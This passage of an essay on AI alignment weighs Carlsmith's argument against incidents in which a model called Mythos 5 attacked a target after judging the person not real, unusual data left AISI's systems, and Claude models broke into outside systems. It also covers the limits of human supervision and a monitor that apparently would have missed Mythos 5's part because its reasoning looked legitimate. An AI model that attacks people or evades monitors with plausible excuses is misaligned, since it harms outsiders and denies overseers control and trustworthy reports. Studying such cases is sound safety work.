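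In the AISI replay, Mythos 5 could say that attacking a real person was out of bounds, but it attacked its target after deciding that the person wasn't real. This is a further problem for Carlsmith's argument, which assumes that a classification is under less pressure than a maximum. Here the task seems to have put the classification under a great deal of pressure. A rule against harming people gives little protection if the agent also decides who is real and has something to gain from the answer. In Carlsmith's favour, most of the newer models ruled out the attack as outside the task or harmful. Mythos 5 also fits his observation that misbehaving AI systems mostly pursue goals that people can recognize, since it was trying to complete the exercise it had been set.

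### Who can say no

AI systems currently depend on people more than any ruler ever has, since people supply their hardware and electricity and can switch them off. For now, this dependence supports the optimists' view. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that AI systems nonetheless lack the norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate work to people. An employee who attacked a stranger's software project would risk losing her job and perhaps going to prison, and a colleague would probably have talked her out of it first. An AI system is restrained only by its human supervisors, whose judgements are biased and shift with context, and who disagree about values. They have limited attention, find it hard to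 work out what would have happened otherwise, and can't check work beyond their own expertise. Mao had some of these problems with his harvest reports, even though he could in principle have inspected the fields himself.

Existing supervision suggests that serious misbehaviour is rare. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research when four leading models were used as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of tests, training and other internal work. The search found four cases, all already known to the company, in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and nothing else as severe.

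Both results have limits. The search began by looking for signs of internet access, and a model without access can't attack anyone outside. It also relied on Claude to review the records, and a plausible excuse can mislead a reviewer. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's part in the earlier incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests, so a model that wrongly decides a stranger is simulated should be unable to reach them.
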